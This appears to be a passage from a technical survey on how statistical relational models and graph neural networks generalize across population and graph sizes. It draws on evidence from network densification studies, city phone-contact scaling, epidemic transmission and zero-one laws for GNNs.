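Except for L2 regularization on Friends & Smokers, every method raised the likelihood of the target sets by several orders of magnitude on every dataset, and the gains grew with the size of the target. L1 and L2 otherwise performed about equally well. They use the same weights at every size, yet they outperformed weight scaling on two datasets, so it is unclear whether taking the target size into account helps.

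These large gains in likelihood can come from very small improvements in the probability of each fact. A world of 500 people with facts about smoking, cancer and friendship contains about 250,000 facts, so an average rise of less than 0.01% in the probability of each fact is enough to make the whole world a million times more likely. The results show which method fits the larger world better, but not whether its predictions about individuals are good.

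Chen et al. chose the strength of the penalty by trying values between 0.01 and 100 and keeping the one that performed best on the smallest target sets. They note that this slightly favours L1 and L2 at that size. It also requires data that someone with a single small sample would not have.

The tests also cover only worlds in which the share of pairs that are related stays the same on average as the number of entities grows. This holds for the IMDB, WebKB and Nations targets because they are random subsets of the same databases as the training samples. In Friends & Smokers, two people are friends with probability 0.8 if they have the same smoking habit and 0.1 otherwise, whatever the population, so the average person among 500 has about 230 friends. These conditions favour methods that make a model more nearly projective.

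To test the theory precisely, Chen et al. computed exact likelihoods instead of using the approximations common in Markov logic. They used lifted inference, which saves work by treating interchangeable entities together. Lifted inference is feasible only for some sets of rules, so they took most of their rules from a learning method that produces suitable ones. For Nations, where the search for rules was too large, they wrote 50 rules by hand. Their results may not hold for networks with more complicated rules.

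### When the small world is complete

A university with 12 courses differs from a random sample of 12 courses at a university with 36. If every student takes six courses, the sample includes an average of two courses per student from the larger university, while students at the smaller one take all six of theirs from its 12. In *Adaptive Markov Logic Networks* (2010), Jain, Barthels and Beetz studied complete worlds like these universities, where some probabilities must change with size for the model to be right.

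In their simulated university, there are always six beginners' courses, and the rest are advanced. Master's students choose advanced courses two-thirds of the time, so they take four each. With N courses in total, a master's student takes a given advanced course with probability

4 / (N − 6),

which is 0.67 for 12 courses and 0.13 for 36.

Keeping the weights fixed and adding a strict rule that each student takes six courses is not enough. Jain and colleagues show why with an example about families. Every child has exactly two parents among the adults, and is four times as likely to be related to a given adult if both or neither have a certain trait. They trained networks with the two-parent rule on databases of 10, 100 and 200 children, each with twice as many adults as children. They then applied the networks to a world of two children and four adults, in which one child and one adult were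 known to have the trait. The networks gave a probability between 0.60 and 0.62 that this adult is a parent of this child, but the correct value is 0.83.

The strict rule fixes the number of parents but not the strength of the preference, because Markov logic weights represent odds. With four adults, the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the odds are 4 and 1/4, which differ by a factor of 16. With 200 adults, the probabilities are 0.016 and 0.004, and the odds differ by a factor of only about four. Keeping the same ratio of probabilities therefore requires different weights in worlds of different sizes.

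Training at a single size also leaves the weights undetermined. Suppose the rules include "x is a bachelor's student" and a set of rules that cover every combination of a bachelor's student, a course type, and whether the student takes the course. For each bachelor's student and course, exactly one rule in the set is true. Suppose we add 1 to the weight of "x is a bachelor's student" and subtract 1/24 from each weight in the set. With 24 courses, the subtractions total 1 for each bachelor's student, so they cancel the addition and no probability changes. With 48 courses, they total 2. If the original weights made two-thirds of students bachelor's students at both sizes, the new weights would still do so with 24 courses but would give only 42% with 48. Jain and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing the weights of one-variable rules, such as "x is a bachelor's student", from the observed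 frequencies before learning the others.

Their adaptive networks then learn the weights separately from databases of several sizes and fit a curve to each weight,

w(N) = a + b · ln N + c · N.

The researchers tested five sizes between 12 and 36 courses, using several databases of 45 students at each size. The adaptive network closely matched the correct probability that a master's student takes a given advanced course. A network with fixed weights had a relative error above 90%. This comparison was harsh, because they had trained that network on one database as large as all the others combined and then applied it to much smaller universities. In another test, they removed the six-course rule. The adaptive network still predicted almost exactly six courses per student at every size, while a network with fixed weights did so only at its training size.

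Jain and colleagues tested their networks at sizes close to those used in training. Curves fitted to small worlds can be unreliable for much larger ones. An error of 0.001 in c makes the weight wrong by 0.1 for 100 people and by 1 for 1,000, and the error applies to every grounding of the rule.

Weight scaling avoids this problem by fixing the form of the curve in advance. Mittal and colleagues reported that it lets weights learned from small worlds generalize to much larger ones, and that it performed significantly better than existing methods on three benchmark networks. But the fixed form can be wrong. In the university, the log-odds that a master's student takes a given advanced course fall from 0.7 with 12 courses to −1.9 with 36, and keep falling as the university grows. Dividing the weights by the number of courses would instead move these log-odds towards zero, so the model would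 predict that each student in a very large university takes about half of the advanced courses.

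## What data from real populations of different sizes show

A model whose probabilities change as the population grows is wrong only if the frequencies it describes stay constant. In the simulated university, a student's chance of taking a given course did fall as the number of courses rose. Researchers have to measure frequencies in populations of several sizes to find out which ones stay constant.

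### Age and film ratings

Poole and colleagues used a public dataset from MovieLens, a website where people rate films. They grouped users by the number of films they had rated, with at least 20 users in each group, and plotted the share of each group aged between 25 and 45. Here n is the number of films a user has rated, so one dataset covers many values of n. The plot runs from about n = 20 to about n = 600.

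The simplest Markov logic network for these data has rules that contain only "x is aged 25 to 45" and "x rated y". By the third of Poole and colleagues' propositions, the probability that someone is in this age group must then either be the same for every n or tend to 0 or 1 as n grows. They expected neither, because age is probably related to how many films people rate, but the users who rate the most are unlikely to be all inside or all outside this age group. They therefore rejected these models without fitting any weights, but allowed that more complicated rules might work.

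The argument depends heavily on prior knowledge, because the plot stops at about 600 films. Suppose the share rose from 0.5 among people with 20 ratings to 0.6 among people with 600. A model whose log-odds grow by 0.0007 per film would fit this well, and it would not predict 0.999 until about 10,000 films. The data would support the model over the observed range, and only our expectations about larger n would count against it. The plot also compares different people. Rating more films does not change anyone's age, so the pattern reflects who rates many films, not what happens to a person as n grows.

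Extrapolation is riskier when rules have more variables. If a rule about a fact Q has two variables that range over the same population of size n, the log-odds of Q can contain a term in n². Poole and colleagues imagine fitting such a model to data with n between 0 and 50. One fit gives log-odds of 0.01n² − n + 16, and another gives −0.01n² − 0.2n + 8.

| n | Log-odds, first fit | Probability | Log-odds, second fit | Probability |
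|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.999 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | −9 | 0.0001 | −27 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80 | 0 | 0.5 | −72 | 5 × 10⁻³² |
| 100 | 16 | 0.9999999 | −112 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |

Up to n = 50, the two probabilities never differ by more than 0.025. The log-odds are already far apart at n = 50, but both probabilities are so close to zero that even under the first fit, Q would be true only about once in 8,000 observations. The first curve reaches its lowest point at n = 50, where the data end, and then rises. By n = 100, the probability of Q is close to 1 under the first fit and close to 0 under the second.

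### How links multiply as networks grow

In a projective model, the number of links grows in proportion to n². If each pair is linked with probability θ/n, it grows in proportion to n. Leskovec, Kleinberg and Faloutsos (2008), in *Graph Evolution*, found that real networks tend to fall between the two. They followed 12 networks over time and found that the number of links e and the number of nodes n were related by

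e ∝ nᵃ,

with a between 1.08 and 1.68. This is called densification, because the average number of links per node rises as the network grows.

| Network | Final number of nodes | Exponent a | Rise in links per node when n grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in theoretical high-energy physics | 29,555 | 1.68 | 4.8 times |
| Citations between US patents | 3,923,922 | 1.66 | 4.6 times |
| Product recommendations | 3,943,084 | 1.26 | 1.8 times |
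| Internet subnetworks | 6,474 | 1.18 | 1.5 times |
| Email | 35,756 | 1.12 | 1.3 times |
| Actors and films | 1,230,276 | 1.11 | 1.3 times |

The network of actors and films grew 160-fold, from 7,690 nodes in 1910 to about 1.2 million in 2004, while its links grew 310-fold. Links would have grown 160-fold if the number per node had stayed constant, and about 20,000-fold if the probability of a link between each actor and film had stayed constant.

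Some of this densification may come from how researchers collect data. A citation dataset that starts in 1993 lacks older papers, so the early papers in it seem to cite fewer papers than they did. Leskovec and colleagues judged this effect to be minor after the first few years. For patents, they had complete reference lists, which grew longer over time, so missing records cannot explain that increase.

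*Densification Arising from Sampling Fixed Graphs*, by Pedarsani, Figueiredo and Grossglauser, shows that a network can appear to densify even when it does not change. A person appears in an email log only after sending or receiving a message. Suppose 1,000 people have ten contacts each, which makes 5,000 links. When the log has captured 1% of the links, it shows 50 links among about 96 people, or about one contact each. At 10% it shows 1.5 contacts each, and at 50% it shows five. In an email log from the Swiss university EPFL, Pedarsani and colleagues found an exponent of 1.57 over 89 weeks. They do not claim that this mechanism explains every case. But it could also affect the Internet data, because researchers discover that network's nodes through its links. Leskovec and colleagues had considered those data free of the problem of missing early records.

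Records of contacts also omit people who currently have none. *Two types of densification scaling in the evolution of temporal networks* (Kobayashi and Génois, 2020) models the probability of a link between i and j as κaᵢaⱼ, where aᵢ is a hidden activity level between 0 and 1. With κ fixed, this is a projective model. If κ = 0.05, a population of 20 has 2.4 links on average, and about four people have any. A population of 200 has 249 links, and about 160 people have at least one. Counting only the people with links gives an exponent of 1.27, although links grow with an exponent of about 2 in the whole population. An observed exponent below 2 therefore does not by itself rule out a projective model.

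Kobayashi and Génois fitted two versions of this model to six datasets. The version with a changing population and fixed κ fitted better for loans between Italian banks, emails at Enron, messages between students and a set of phone calls. The version with a fixed population and changing κ fitted better for London's hire bikes and face-to-face contacts in a French school. Their method assumes that only one of the two changes. *The switching mechanisms of social network densification* (2020), a later study of human contact networks, reports a mixture of both patterns. *Identifying the temporal dynamics of densification and sparsification in human contact networks* (2022) reports that the constant exponent holds only for small to intermediate numbers of active people, and that activity falls rapidly as the population grows. When population and activity level change together, a plot of links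 against people cannot isolate the effect of n.

These studies all follow networks over time, whereas Dutta, Ray and Clauset (2026), in *Scaling laws in empirical networks*, compared 254 networks with between about ten and ten million nodes. The average number of links per node grew as n^0.13 in social networks and as n^0.04 in biological ones, though the biological estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no growth. On this trend, a social network of a million people would have about 2.5 times as many links per person as one of a thousand. However, links per person can differ by a factor of nearly 100 between social networks of the same size, so the trend is a poor guide to how any particular network will grow.

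We can't read the exponent directly from a sample of one network either. Xu (2026) points out in *Partially Observed Sparse Graphs* that the exponent is a property of the whole network, not a statistic of the sample. If we extrapolate from 1,000 nodes to a million, an error of 0.1 in the exponent makes the predicted number of links wrong by a factor of two.

### Contacts in large cities

Cities let us compare populations of different sizes within one country. *The scaling of human interactions with city size* (Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2012) analysed 15 months of calls by customers of one Portuguese mobile operator, about 20% of the population. It counted two people as contacts if each had called the other. The total number of contacts in a city grew as the population to the power 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.14). The paper describes this as about 12% more contacts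 per person for each doubling of the population, but 2^0.12 is 1.09, so the increase is about 9%. Landline calls in 24 British cities gave an exponent of 1.08.

The Portuguese exponent depends somewhat on which calls are counted and how cities are defined. Including unreturned calls raises it to 1.24. Using nine larger urban zones instead of 140 cities lowers it to 1.05, and the confidence interval then reaches 1.00, the value that would mean no increase per person. *Wandering in cities* (2015) notes that nine zones are too few for a firm conclusion.

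The same data bear on the rule "friends of friends are friends". On average, about 25% of the possible links between a person's contacts existed in small towns and large cities alike, even though the number of contacts changed with city size. If people chose contacts at random, this share would fall rapidly as cities grew. Clustering may not be this stable more widely, however. Across Dutta and colleagues' social networks, a related measure of clustering fell with network size n as n^−0.3, or to about an eighth in a network a thousand times larger. Their measure gives more weight to people with many contacts, and they compared different kinds of social network, whereas Schläpfer and colleagues compared cities within one phone network.

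Alencar, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data*, repeated the comparison for Brazil's 100 largest cities, using 3.1 billion call records. Total contacts grew with an exponent of 1.15 when they measured a city's size by the phone operator's users there, and 1.49 when they used its population. The exponents differ because the number of users grew as the population to the power 1.29. They inferred an exponent of 1.19 for the whole population by assuming that the average number of contacts does not depend on the share of people in the sample.

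This assumption is questionable because the data contain only contacts between the operator's own users. If those users were a random subset of each city, observed contacts per user would rise in proportion to the operator's share, which grew as population to the power 0.29. Observed contacts per user grew only as population to the power 0.19, so the operator's larger share in big cities could account for the whole increase. Customers of one operator may call each other more than chance would suggest, which would weaken this effect. In Portugal, Schläpfer and colleagues found no consistent trend in the operator's share with city size, so their result is less likely to be affected by this problem.

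### Whether infection follows the number or the share

Epidemiologists have long debated whether infection depends on the number of infected individuals or on their proportion. Let S be the number of susceptible individuals, I the number infected and N the population size. The rate of new infections is

βSI under density-dependent transmission, and βSI/N under frequency-dependent transmission,

where β is a constant. The first formula matches the case in which Anna and Bob see all their friends every day, and the second matches the case in which each sees one friend a day.

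The choice between density-dependent and frequency-dependent transmission affects policy. Density-dependent transmission implies a threshold density below which a disease cannot invade, and authorities often cull wildlife to get below it (McCallum, 2001). Suppose each infected animal initially infects two others in a population of 100. If a cull leaves 40 animals in the same area, this number falls to 0.8 under density-dependent transmission and the outbreak dies out, but it stays at two under frequency-dependent transmission.

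One experiment shows why several population sizes are needed to distinguish the formulas. *Quantifying Transmission of Highly Pathogenic and Low Pathogenicity H7N1 Avian Influenza* describes groups in which one infected turkey joined 10, 20 or 40 others. For the highly pathogenic strain, the frequency-dependent and density-dependent formulas fitted each group almost equally well when β could differ between groups. When all three groups had to share one β, the log-likelihood was −16.17 with the frequency-dependent formula and −24.34 with the density-dependent one, so the data were about 3,500 times as probable under the frequency-dependent formula. For the low pathogenicity strain, the two groups had 41 and 42 birds, and the comparison could not distinguish the formulas. The result for the highly pathogenic strain is good evidence about groups of 11 to 41 turkeys, but we can't assume that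 it holds for a farm with 10,000.

Findings for other diseases differ. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* (Ferrari, Perkins and colleagues, 2011) lists 15 findings. Seven support frequency dependence, including those for measles and smallpox, two support some form of density dependence, and four fit neither formula. The remaining two come from studies of cowpox in rodents. One study found equal support for both formulas. The other, *Host-pathogen time series data in wildlife support a transmission function* (Smith, Telfer and colleagues, 2009), supported a formula between them. Begon, Telfer and colleagues, in *Effects of abundance on infection in natural populations*, followed four populations of field voles for six years. The share of infected voles rose with population size, which counts against pure frequency dependence, but the evidence for a threshold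 was inconclusive.

Ferrari and colleagues also noticed that measles looks density-dependent within a city and frequency-dependent across cities. They explained this with simulated contact networks of 100 to 10,000 individuals. At each step, every infected contact passed on the disease with the same probability, so a person's risk depended on how many of their contacts were infected. When people averaged six contacts in networks of every size, infection across networks depended on the infected share of the population. It depended on the number of infected people only when the average number of contacts grew in proportion to the population. The same local rule can therefore produce either formula, depending on how the number of contacts changes with population size.

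If infectious contacts grew with city size as phone contacts do in Portugal, a person in a city 1,000 times larger would have about 2.3 times as many. The rate of infection would increase slightly with city size, which neither formula predicts. Schläpfer and colleagues found a similar increase when they simulated an infection on the phone network. The speed at which it reached its first 100 people grew as the population to the power 0.11 to 0.15. But phone contacts are only a rough substitute for the contacts that spread a disease.

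Even a well-measured relation between infection and population size may not be due to size alone. In an experiment that Ferrari and colleagues describe, Ryder and colleagues independently varied the density of ladybirds and the share that carried a sexually transmitted mite. Biologists usually expect such infections to be frequency-dependent because they assume that the number of mates does not change with density. But infection rates rose with density, because crowded ladybirds mated more promiscuously.

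## Graph neural networks on graphs larger than those they were trained on

In the relational models discussed so far, people usually write the rules, or an algorithm searches for them, and learning then sets their weights. A graph neural network instead learns from examples how to update each node using information from its neighbours, without explicit rules. Because it applies the same learned functions at every node, it can run on a graph of any size, but its predictions on larger graphs may be wrong. Their accuracy depends largely on whether the network adds up or averages the information from each node's neighbours, the same choice between counts and proportions that modellers face with weighted rules.

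### How messages pass between neighbours

Each node starts with a list of numbers called its features, such as a person's age and a 1 or 0 for whether the person smokes. A network consists of layers. In each layer, every node combines the lists of its neighbours into one list and computes its own new state from the result:

new state of v = φ( old state of v, AGG{ states of v's neighbours } ).

Training sets the weights inside φ and AGG, and every node uses the same weights. After one layer, Anna's state depends on her friends, and after two it also depends on their friends. The network predicts something about Anna from her final state. For a prediction about the whole graph, it first pools the final states of all nodes, for example by averaging them.

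The aggregation function AGG, usually the sum, mean or maximum, has to accept any number of neighbours in any order. For the smoking feature, the sum is the number of Anna's friends who smoke, so it behaves like an unscaled weighted rule. The mean is the share who smoke, so it behaves like a scaled one. The maximum shows whether at least one friend smokes, so it behaves like "there exists". The mean is the same whether one of two friends smokes or fifty of a hundred do. The sum distinguishes these cases, but its size depends on how many friends people have.

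### When a sum leaves the training range

Suppose we train a network on towns of 50 people, where 30% of people smoke and any two people are friends with probability 0.2. We then apply it to a town of 1,000. The table shows what each aggregation function produces for a typical person, with standard deviations.

| | 50 people | 1,000 people, same probability of friendship | 1,000 people, same number of friends |
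|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Sum (smoking friends) | 3 ± 1.7 | 60 ± 7.5 | 3 ± 1.7 |
| Mean (share of friends who smoke) | 0.30 ± 0.15 | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.15 |
| Maximum equals 1 | for 95% of people | for everyone | for 95% of people |

Almost nobody in the small towns has more than nine smoking friends. If the quantity to predict rises by 0.1 with each smoking friend, the functions 0.1s and min(0.1s, 1) fit the training data equally well, where s is the sum that counts a person's smoking friends. For someone with 60 smoking friends, the functions give 6 and 1 respectively. We cannot tell from the training data which function the network has learned.

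The mean stays within the training range, but it varies much less from person to person in the large town because each person's friends are a large sample of the same population. If the network relies on differences between people's neighbourhoods to make its predictions, it has less information to use. None of these changes occurs if people in the large town still have ten friends each. The changes result from a node's number of neighbours, called its degree, and n matters only because it changes the degree.

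*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), by Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, extends this reasoning to larger neighbourhoods using d-patterns. A node's 0-pattern is its own features. Its 1-pattern adds how many neighbours have each 0-pattern, its 2-pattern adds how many neighbours have each 1-pattern, and so on. A network with d layers gives the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern, so training constrains its output only for patterns that occur in the training graphs. If the probability of friendship stays at 0.2 as the town grows, the small and large towns share almost no 1-patterns, but if the number of friends per person stays at ten, the same patterns occur in nearly the same proportions in both.

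Yehudai and colleagues conclude that networks have difficulty generalizing when local structures differ between training and test graphs. Their analysis assumes that these structures change with graph size, and it doesn't describe a limit. It also doesn't imply that a network will always fail, since one may happen to learn the right function. If the local structures keep their proportions and the right answer for each stays the same, the average error per node doesn't change with graph size.

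### Why large random graphs can all get the same answer

In *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks*, Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan (2023) proved a counterpart to the zero-one law of first-order logic for networks that answer yes or no about a whole graph. In the random graphs they studied, each pair of nodes is linked with a fixed probability, and each node's features are drawn independently from the same distribution. As the number of nodes grows, the probability that a given network answers "yes" tends to 0 or 1.

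The theorem covers both networks that use the mean and graph convolutional networks, a popular type that divides each neighbour's contribution by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. On these random graphs, that is almost the same as taking a mean. The features must not take extreme values too often, the functions in each layer must have bounded slope, and the network must average its final states. Its limiting value must also not lie exactly on the boundary between yes and no. Nearly all networks of these types used in practice meet these conditions, trained or not.

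The proof follows the narrowing of the mean seen in the example. Every node has about rn neighbours, so the mean over them approaches the average feature μ₀, and all nodes end the first layer in nearly the same state. The same happens in each later layer, which gives

μₜ = act(Wₜ μₜ₋₁ + bₜ),

where Wₜ and bₜ are the layer's weights and act is its fixed nonlinear function. Suppose the average feature is 0.5, the first layer doubles its input and subtracts 0.4, the second subtracts its input from 1, and act leaves these values unchanged. The states then approach 0.6 and then 0.4. If the network answers "yes" above 0.5, it will answer "no" for almost every large random graph. The links have dropped out of the calculation entirely, so this network can't even distinguish graphs with r = 0.1 from graphs with r = 0.9.

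Networks with sums reach a constant answer in a different way. The theorem requires act to be flat outside some range, for example by cutting off values below −1 and above 1. Suppose a layer multiplies the sum over neighbours by 0.3 and the sum over all nodes by −0.1, and the average feature is again 0.5. The expected input to act is

n · (0.3r − 0.1) · 0.5.

With 10,000 nodes, this is 250 for r = 0.5 and −50 for r = 0.3. After the cut-off, practically every node has state 1 when r = 0.5 and −1 when r = 0.3. The network's constant output can therefore depend on density, but it switches abruptly at r = 1/3, much like the phase transition in Poole and colleagues' village fair example.

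Adam-Day and colleagues tested ten randomly weighted networks of each kind, with one to three layers, and set r = 1/2. Graph convolutional networks and networks that aggregate by mean settled on a constant answer by about 1,000 nodes. Networks that aggregate by sum converged more slowly as graphs grew, and were tested on up to 100,000 nodes. The tests confirm that convergence can happen at realistic graph sizes, but because the weights were random, they do not measure how much convergence harms a trained network on a useful task.

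A constant answer can also be correct. "Does everyone have a friend?" is true of almost every large random graph with fixed r, so a network that always answers "yes" makes few mistakes. "Is the number of nodes even?" follows no zero-one law, and a constant answer is wrong for every second size. Adam-Day and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a property obeys a zero-one law for r = 1/2, then for any share below 100%, some network with sums and random node features is right on at least that share of the graphs of each size. This network counts the nodes, handles small graphs case by case, and gives a constant answer above a threshold. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training on small graphs would find it.

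### What sparse graphs leave visible

*Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks whose outputs are numbers, such as class probabilities. The theorem covers means and attention, which is a weighted mean with learned weights. It also covers several kinds of sparse graph, including ones with a constant average degree and ones in which a few nodes have very many links. The features must still be independent of each other and of the links, and they must be bounded. Under these conditions, the output for the whole graph converges to a constant.

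The effect on individual nodes depends on the graph's density. In denser graphs, the output for nearly every node comes to depend only on that node's own features, so links no longer help. In a graph with constant average degree, a node's output can still depend on its neighbourhood, but the average over all nodes becomes constant because each kind of neighbourhood makes up a fixed share of a large graph. For example, if each pair of nodes in a graph of n nodes is linked with probability 1/n, about 37% of nodes have no neighbours when the graph is large. A network can still identify these nodes, even though their share no longer distinguishes one graph from another.

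A limit may not exist if density changes erratically as the number of nodes, n, grows. Adam-Day and colleagues give an example in which the probability of a link is 1/2 when n is even and 1/n when n is odd, so the share of nodes without neighbours alternates between almost 0 and about 0.37.

They also ran five networks with random weights on geographic graphs from Alaska, with about 1,000 to 90,000 nodes. These graphs fit none of the random models in the theorem, but the outputs still became more alike as size increased, though more slowly than on random graphs. The theorem still holds if each node also receives the probabilities that random walks starting there return after a given number of steps, even though these depend on the links. It does not cover initial features that depend on the links in other ways, or networks that use sums without a cut-off, whose values can grow without limit.

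### Transfer between graphs of different sizes

Another group of theorems concerns graphs drawn from a single limit object called a graphon, which is a function W(x,y) with values between 0 and 1. To draw a graph, we give each node a random number between 0 and 1 and link each pair of nodes with probability W(x,y), where x and y are their numbers. Jaeger and Schulte's construction for projective models is the same, except that it also draws a random number for the whole world. Like other projective models, a graphon cannot produce sparse graphs.

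Adam-Day and colleagues explain that Keriven, Levie and others proved that the outputs of certain networks on such graphs converge to those of a continuous version of the network run on the limit object. The limit can differ between nodes. Suppose nodes in one half of a graph link to each other with probability 0.9 and all other pairs link with probability 0.1. If a network adds 1 for each neighbour and divides by n, the result is about 0.5 for nodes in the densely linked half and 0.1 for the others. The standard deviation of the result in the densely linked half is 0.03 with 100 nodes and 0.003 with 10,000, so the network can separate the halves at either size, and does so better at the larger one. An ordinary mean over neighbours would give 1 for every node and so could not separate the halves.

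Two large graphs from the same graphon therefore get similar outputs, while graphs from different graphons can get different ones. This is useful when the right answer also depends only on the graphon. This holds for the share of other people who are Anna's friends, but not for the number of her friends, which also depends on the size of the graph.

*On Transferring Transferability* (2025), by Levin, Ma, Díaz and Villar, sets out a more general theory for sets, graphs and point clouds. It specifies which inputs of different sizes count as equivalent and defines distances between them even when they are not equivalent. Under these definitions, a network transfers if it is continuous, meaning that inputs close together produce similar outputs whatever their sizes.

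Whether a network should aggregate with a mean or a sum depends on which inputs of different sizes are treated as equivalent. Take two entities with values 0.2 and 0.4. Copying each once leaves the mean at 0.3 but doubles the sum from 0.6 to 1.2. Adding two entities with value 0 instead leaves the sum at 0.6 but halves the mean to 0.15. A mean therefore suits worlds that grow by adding entities with the same mix of values, and a sum suits worlds that grow by adding entities that contribute nothing. Levin and colleagues derive size generalization from transferability, but continuity of the network alone cannot guarantee accuracy. For example, a network that always outputs 7 is continuous. A guarantee also requires that the true answer change little between nearby inputs and that the training examples lie near enough to the larger ones.

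### Shortest paths from a handful of examples

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of continuity to guarantee correct answers on graphs of every size. Suppose every possible input is within a distance of 0.01 of some example in a finite training set, and between any two inputs, the true answer and the network's output each change by no more than the distance. If the network's error on the training examples is at most 0.01, its error on any input is at most 0.03. The training error contributes up to 0.01, and the changes in the true answer and in the output contribute up to 0.01 each. A penalty on the weights during training keeps the network's output from changing too fast.

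Such a finite set exists for networks that use means, maximums, minimums, or sums divided by a suitable factor, but not for ordinary sums when degrees are unlimited. In a graph of n people who are all friends with each other, each person has n − 1 friends. If a network counts friends and its output differs between two graphs by at most the distance between them, then the graphs for different values of n must be at least 1 apart, so no finite set of examples can be close to all of them. This shows that the proof does not apply to ordinary sums, but it does not show that networks using them must fail.

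For shortest paths, Wittig and colleagues went further and specified the training graphs. They studied the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which gives the starting node distance 0 and every other node a large number. In each step, every node v updates its distance:

new distance of v = min over v and its neighbours u of (distance of u + length of the link from u to v),

where the link from v to itself has length 0. If A is 3 km from B, B is 4 km from C, and a direct road from A to C is 10 km long, C has distance 10 after one step and 7 after two. After K steps, each node has the length of the shortest route with at most K links.

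A network with K layers and minimum aggregation can compute K-step distances exactly. Wittig and colleagues proved that K + 1 training graphs, each a simple path, are enough to teach it to approximate these distances on any graph, if the loss includes a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, with a different strength for each layer. If training brings the loss to within ε of its lowest possible value, with ε below 1/2, the network computes every K-step distance x to within ε(x + 1). With ε = 0.01, a distance of 99 is off by at most 1, regardless of the graph's size.

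Minimum aggregation suits this task because adding neighbours to a node can lower the minimum but never raise it. The shortest route is itself a path, so paths contain all the arithmetic the network needs to learn. However, the theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training gets close enough to the lowest loss. The penalty strength and the link lengths in the training graphs also grow exponentially with K.

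The guarantee covers only K steps, which may be too few to find every shortest path. On a path of 1,024 nodes, finding the distance from one end to the other takes 1,023 steps. PageRank, which scores web pages by their links, is easier because later steps matter less. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, 29 steps bring every score within 0.01 of its final value on a graph of any size.

Wittig and colleagues trained two-layer networks on path graphs to perform two steps, then tested them on much more varied graphs. They measured error as the difference between the predicted and true distance, divided by the true distance plus 1.

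| Test graphs | Average degree at 64 and 1,024 nodes | Error at 64 nodes | Error at 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, constant average degree | 6.4 and 6.4 | 0.0035 | 0.0030 |
| Random, link probability 0.1 | 6.3 and 102 | 0.0034 | 0.0038 |
| Mixture of random, complete, star and path graphs | Varies | 0.0032 | 0.0033 |

Accuracy barely changed even when the average degree rose 16-fold, as the theory predicts for a minimum. The trained weights also support the explanation, since most were zero and the rest tended to be positive, which is roughly what a network needs to only add lengths. On two real citation networks, the error was about 0.008.

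The special penalty improved accuracy but may not be why the error stayed stable across graph sizes. With an ordinary penalty on absolute weights, the error was 0.0061 at 64 nodes and 0.0056 at 1,024. With a penalty on squared weights, the errors at those sizes were 0.034 and 0.037 and varied much more between runs.

Wittig and colleagues also observed the limit on the number of steps. When they used a two-layer network for three steps, the error was 1.54 at 64 nodes. A three-layer network reduced it to 0.0075, and applying the original two-layer network twice gave four steps with an error of 0.004.

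### Finding communities and counting triangles

*GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) tests generalization on a task that has no exact algorithm for the network to learn. The software generates families of artificial graphs in which nodes belong to communities. Each community has the same typical features and the same tendencies to form links in every graph where it appears. The researchers trained several types of network on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of 250 to 400 nodes and of 550 to 700 nodes.

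When the task was to identify each node's community, accuracy fell by only about 2%. Two types of network with more global components lost slightly more. By default, the software sets the average degree between 1 and 5 whatever the size of the graph, so nodes in larger graphs have similar neighbourhoods to those in training. We would therefore expect a small loss from Yehudai and colleagues' analysis. The theorems about constant outputs do not apply here because they assume independent features, and these features carry information about communities.

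Van Langendonck and colleagues also changed the average degree by 4 while keeping the range of graph sizes the same. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), a standard type that sums over neighbours, was highly sensitive to this change when trained on low-degree graphs. The two tests together suggest that degree can matter more than the number of nodes in tasks about individual nodes.

Three types of network could count the triangles in a whole graph at the training size: GIN, neural sheaf diffusion, and a graph transformer called GPS. GIN failed to generalize to larger graphs. The other two remained accurate, although neural sheaf diffusion ran out of memory on the largest graphs. Van Langendonck and colleagues suggest that traditional message-passing networks, such as GIN, overfit to the sizes of their training graphs.

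A more specific possible reason is that GIN estimated the number of triangles from other quantities that correlated with it in small graphs, because ordinary message passing cannot always detect triangles. If all nodes have the same features, it cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes, since every node has two identical neighbours in both cases. Such correlations can change with graph size. In a simple random graph with an average degree of 3, we expect about 4.5 triangles whether there are 100 nodes or 600. A network that adds up a typical contribution from each node would predict six times as many in the larger graph.

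GPS and neural sheaf diffusion also received information about each node's position. One option was the probability that a random walk returns to its starting node after a given number of steps. For three steps, this probability is 1/4 in an isolated triangle and 0 in a ring of six nodes, so it reveals triangles directly. The comparison therefore does not show whether the networks' design or their additional input made the difference.

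### When a few nodes acquire thousands of neighbours

An average degree that stays constant can hide large changes for some nodes. Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026), in *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, studied networks that learn how quantities at the nodes change over time. The rate of change at node i is

f(xᵢ) + g(xᵢ) · Σⱼ h(xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the neighbours of i, and f, g and h are small neural networks. The true systems had the same form. They included an epidemic, a chemical reaction, gene regulation, population growth and brain activity. For each system and each kind of graph, Laber and colleagues trained a model on one graph of 64 nodes with 256 different starting conditions. They tested it on graphs of up to 8,192 nodes generated with the same settings.

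When degrees were fairly even, the errors stayed constant or rose slowly for all five systems. When degrees were very uneven, the errors rose with graph size for every system except the epidemic. How strongly neighbours clustered made little difference.

In these graphs, the share of nodes with degree k falls roughly as k^−γ, so the largest degree grows approximately as n^(1/(γ−1)), where n is the number of nodes. From 64 to 8,192 nodes, the largest degree rises about fivefold for γ = 3.9, the setting with the most even degrees, and about 80-fold for γ = 2.1, the setting with the most uneven degrees. Most nodes in the larger graph still have few neighbours, but some have far more than any node in training could have.

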